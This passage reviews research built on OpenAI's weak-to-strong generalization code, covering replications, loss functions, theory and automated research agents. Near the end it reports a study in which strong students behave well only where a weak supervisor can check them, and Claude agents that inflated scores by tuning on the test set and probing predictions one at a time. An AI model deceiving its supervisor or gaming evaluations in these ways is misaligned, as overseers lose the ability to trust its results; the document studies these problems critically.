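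The code has no chess experiment, and its two-answer classifier couldn't run one, because the paper's chess models had to write out a move. It also has no bootstrapping, in which a student trained on weak labels produces labels for the next model. A user would have to add that step and divide the data into more parts. The omission matters little for the language datasets, where Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements from bootstrapping.

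The missing reward-model comparisons matter more, because weak supervision worked worst in that setting. The paper's reward models scored two replies to the same conversation and predicted the human preference from the difference. In the code's version of Anthropic HH, the model receives only one of the two conversations, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the paper's reward-modelling results. A closer replication would need an output layer that produces a single score and a loss that compares pairs.

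## Replications and research built on the code, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with newer models, using a package called w2s that builds partly on OpenAI's code. The package restored some of what OpenAI's release had left out, including early stopping and all 22 of the paper's language datasets.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, a student with 16 times as many parameters. It ran SciQ both with and without the supporting passages and added two of its own datasets, for a total of 25. The results cover only 21 of these, because on the other four the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored almost perfectly, leaving no gap to recover.

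EleutherAI trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. As in the paper, it used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training each student. The package also avoids the memory problem in OpenAI's training loop by processing one example at a time. It can do this because it computes the confidence loss threshold from the median of the student's last 32 predictions instead of from the whole batch.

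This study calculates PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. A general bias towards "yes" doesn't affect AUC, which helps with unbalanced datasets. However, the resulting PGR values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets. These runs used the confidence loss by default, so EleutherAI also trained students with ordinary cross-entropy for comparison. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, it would do better on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that account for the size of the differences gave weaker evidence. A t-test on the average difference gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. Both miss the usual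 threshold of 0.05, so on some of the other five datasets the confidence loss probably did worse by a large margin compared with its typical gain.

EleutherAI had expected the confidence loss to have a small effect. Assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, it estimated where its two models would fall on the paper's graph of the loss, and in that region the loss made little difference.

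None of the other changes helped consistently. In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no reliable gain, even though the student was more accurate than its supervisor and its labels should have been better too. EleutherAI also trained probes on the activations at Llama's middle layer, and either dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label or replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on many datasets and better on a few. A loss that rewarded confident predictions without rounding them did not clearly improve on cross-entropy either.

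EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. It also cautioned that its negative results might not hold for larger models, where the confidence loss was much more effective in the paper's experiments.

### More evidence on the confidence loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, got clearer gains from the confidence loss with an even smaller difference in model size. They followed the paper's method with their own code, though their classification runs used the same batch size, number of epochs and pair of learning rates as OpenAI's defaults. Five models of roughly a billion parameters each supervised Qwen-7B on SciQ, and three of the five did so on CosmosQA. The researchers also tried a text-generation task, slot filling,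 in which Llama-2-7B had to extract details such as times and place names from a user's request. The table gives PGR without and then with the confidence loss, averaged over three seeds:

| Supervisor | SciQ | CosmosQA | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.22 → 0.30 | −0.07 → 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.16 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
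| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 → 0.68 | not tested | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| TinyLlama | 0.60 → 0.64 | not tested | 0.00 → −0.25 |

The confidence loss helped with every supervisor on SciQ but hurt with four of the five on slot filling. The gap between supervisor and ceiling on slot filling was less than 10 points, and PGR varied so much between seeds that most of the changes there could be noise. For OPT-1.3B without the confidence loss, the standard deviation of PGR was 0.7.

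Cui and colleagues mainly proposed having several weak models jointly supervise one student. The student learns a distribution over possible class probabilities, so it can represent disagreement among its supervisors. With five supervisors and the confidence loss, this method reached a PGR of 0.83 on SciQ. Without the confidence loss, it reached 0.63, about the same as averaging the training losses from the five sets of labels. Much of the benefit on SciQ therefore seems to depend on combining the method with the confidence loss.

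### Predicting the gain from disagreement

Burns and colleagues had noticed that students who disagreed more with their supervisors often did better. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, worked out conditions under which the disagreement guarantees a gain of at least the same size:

supervisor's loss − student's loss ≥ misfit

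Both losses are cross-entropy against the ground truth. The misfit is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. If the student gives "yes" a probability s and the supervisor gives it w, the divergence is

s × log(s/w) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − w))

The misfit is zero when s and w agree, and about 0.18 when s = 0.3 and w = 0.6. If the supervisor's loss is 0.65 and the average misfit is 0.05, the student's loss is at most 0.60.

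The argument is easiest to see with squared error, for which Charikar and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024. Each possible set of predictions can be treated as a point in space. The predictions the student can produce form a region, and the supervisor's predictions lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region has no dents, the lines from that point to the ground truth and to the supervisor form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is then at least the student's plus the squared distance between the two models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended this to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes both squared error and KL divergence.

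The proof assumes that the student can represent the ground truth exactly (realizability) and that the region is convex. It also requires training to minimise the divergence with the student's prediction as the first argument, as in the formula above, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training puts the supervisor's label first. A single classifier head doesn't satisfy the convexity condition, so the researchers averaged the outputs of 100 heads, which makes the inequality hold up to an error that shrinks as the number of heads grows.

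The inequality guarantees no gain if the student can copy its supervisor perfectly, because the misfit is then zero. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from the part of the supervisor's behaviour that the student fails to reproduce. This result is the mathematical counterpart of the concern about imitation raised in the paper.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran a test on real data, using gpt2 to supervise gpt2-medium, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl on four of the five datasets in OpenAI's codebase. They left out Anthropic HH because OpenAI's example plot for it was extremely noisy and no model appeared to do better than guessing. Every student had a lower test loss than gpt2. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on all four datasets, and on three of them accuracy never fell as student size increased.

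However, the inequality did not quite hold, because the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to the realizability assumption failing, since even students trained on ground truth had a noticeable test loss. When they replaced the ground truth with the best strong model's predictions, gain and misfit matched much more closely. The closer match supports their explanation, but the replacement made the assumption true, so the result gives little indication of how much closer to the real answers a student will get.

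The test trained only the classifier heads and kept the language models fixed. OpenAI's code normally updates the whole model, which gives the student far more freedom to fit its supervisor's mistakes, and the convexity argument no longer applies. The test therefore doesn't show whether misfit predicts the gain in an ordinary run of train_simple.py.

### Averaging out the supervisor's errors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derived a similar inequality without assuming convexity or realizability. They considered the average over many training runs, each with its own supervisor and student. Some of a supervisor's errors depend on which examples it happened to train on. In the ideal case, the student's predictions equal the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. Those errors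 then cancel out, and the student beats the typical supervisor by exactly the amount of variation that the averaging removes. In other cases, the inequality has an extra error term, which the researchers give explicitly.

Xu and colleagues approximated that average by training several copies of one weak model on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had lower test losses than students with a single supervisor. But chance variation made up only a small part of the loss, and most of it was bias, the error that remains after averaging. Larger students improved mainly by reducing bias. Averaging seems to explain only part of the effect, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would need to include what the student learned in pretraining.

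The theory also led them to reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the weak label and the student's prediction. With a weak label of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 0.6, while reverse cross-entropy pushes it towards 1, how strongly depending on the supervisor's confidence. Like the confidence loss, it makes students more decisive, but it never reinforces their disagreement with the supervisor.

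The reverse loss copes well with hesitant labels. When the researchers squeezed all the labels to within a hair of 0.5 without changing which side they were on, students trained with it stayed accurate, while those trained with cross-entropy quickly got worse. Their proposed loss, CACE, uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of weak labels with the lowest confidence and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. They also tested a weighted sum of the two. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for the GPT-2 models on two sets of preference data:

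| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Reverse | CACE | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | gpt2 → medium | 93.05 | 92.81 | 93.00 | 93.44 | 93.32 |
| CAI-Harmless | gpt2 → large | 93.88 | 94.51 | 94.55 | 94.78 | 94.63 |
| CAI-Harmless | medium → large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 95.40 | 95.62 | 95.58 |
| HH-RLHF | gpt2 → medium | 66.15 | 66.21 | 66.44 | 66.18 | 66.65 |
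| HH-RLHF | gpt2 → large | 67.69 | 67.73 | 67.97 | 67.82 | 67.97 |
| HH-RLHF | medium → large | 67.93 | 68.08 | 68.13 | 68.11 | 68.53 |

Either CACE or the weighted sum always matches or beats the best other method, but mostly by only a few tenths of a point. On 4,000 test examples, the standard error of a single run is about 0.4 points for CAI-Harmless and 0.7 for HH-RLHF. The researchers report the best of four to six settings for CACE, the weighted sum and the confidence loss, which favours these methods over plain cross-entropy. The evidence of an improvement is stronger for the Qwen models on HH-RLHF, where Qwen-7B supervising Qwen-14B gave 67.9% with cross-entropy, 69.2% with the confidence loss and 70.9% with the weighted sum. Across the Qwen and GPT-2 models, the confidence loss beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons on HH-RLHF but in only one of six on CAI-Harmless.

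*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that reverse losses beat the standard ones in most settings. It shares several authors with the later study, so the two aren't fully independent. Reverse cross-entropy can also fail badly when used alone. On ImageNet with ViT-B/8, it scored 54.6%, against 66.7% for ordinary cross-entropy and 70.0% for CACE.

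Xu and colleagues wrote their own code but kept close to OpenAI's setup, using the same GPT-2 and Qwen models and almost the same split of SciQ. On ImageNet, their cross-entropy students reached 61.7% with ResNet-50 and 66.7% with ViT-B/8. These results are close to those in OpenAI's README and higher than those in OpenAI's paper, so the README's figures look like the better target for a replication. Their GPT-2 students scored 66% to 68% on HH-RLHF, well above chance. Xu and colleagues used a selected subset of that dataset and a different output layer, so the noise that deterred Mulgund and Pabbaraju may come from how OpenAI's code prepares the data.

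### When the average hides the problem

A student can beat its supervisor on average and still be wrong where the supervisor can't tell. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in reward modelling and preference training, using their own code. They set up conflicting goals, so that a student could score better on one by doing worse on another, such as harmlessness. They found students behaving well in cases the weak supervisor understood and badly in cases it didn't, which they call deception. This pattern could become stronger as the gap between the models grew, and supervising through an intermediate model reduced it somewhat.

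Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a limited measure of safety because it counts every test example equally and can't show whether the strong model's remaining errors are concentrated where its weak supervisor can't detect them. Such errors may also be more common when the capability gap between the two models is large, which is when the experiment is most informative.

### Claude agents search for better methods

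In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise PGR. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both this study and OpenAI's 2023 paper, but the study has its own code. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences, the kind of task that had the worst results in the original experiments.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They could propose ideas, run experiments and share results. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress.

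Some of the successful methods resemble those that had failed for EleutherAI. One compares each weak label with the labels of examples that have similar activations in the strong model, then trains on the half of the data that scores best on this and related measures. It reached 0.75. Another combines the untrained student's own preferences with estimates of how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example to produce corrected labels. It then trains the student and repeats the correction twice, reaching 0.78. The tasks and models differ from EleutherAI's, so these results don't directly contradict its findings, but they do make it unlikely that ordinary training generally elicits nearly everything a strong model knows.

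The 0.97 should be read with caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct answer from whether the score rose. The study also allowed methods that made little use of the weak labels, so a high PGR here doesn't always mean a student generalised well from its supervisor.

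Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's own preferences, and they suspect that it wasn't a good one.

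### What to use in place of GPT-2

OpenAI's scripts still serve as an introduction for beginners. The guide *Getting started with AI alignment research* uses them directly but warns that running them is not straightforward. The GPT-2 family also remains convenient for theorists, who need many small experiments more than they need a capable student model. Xu and colleagues, though, checked their reverse loss on the newer Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

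EleutherAI's w2s is the closest successor for new experiments on the original classification tasks. The command `python run.py --dataset sciq --run_name my_run` runs one dataset, and `--loss xent` switches from the confidence loss to cross-entropy. Users need Meta's permission to download Llama 3. The package saves the supervisor's predictions and the ceiling's results in a shared folder so that later runs can reuse them. Changing either model without also changing `--shared_folder` can mix results from different models.

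Anthropic's release is better suited than OpenAI's to research on new training methods because it includes the chat, mathematics and coding datasets and the tuned baselines. Wen and colleagues chose its two Qwen models partly for speed, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.
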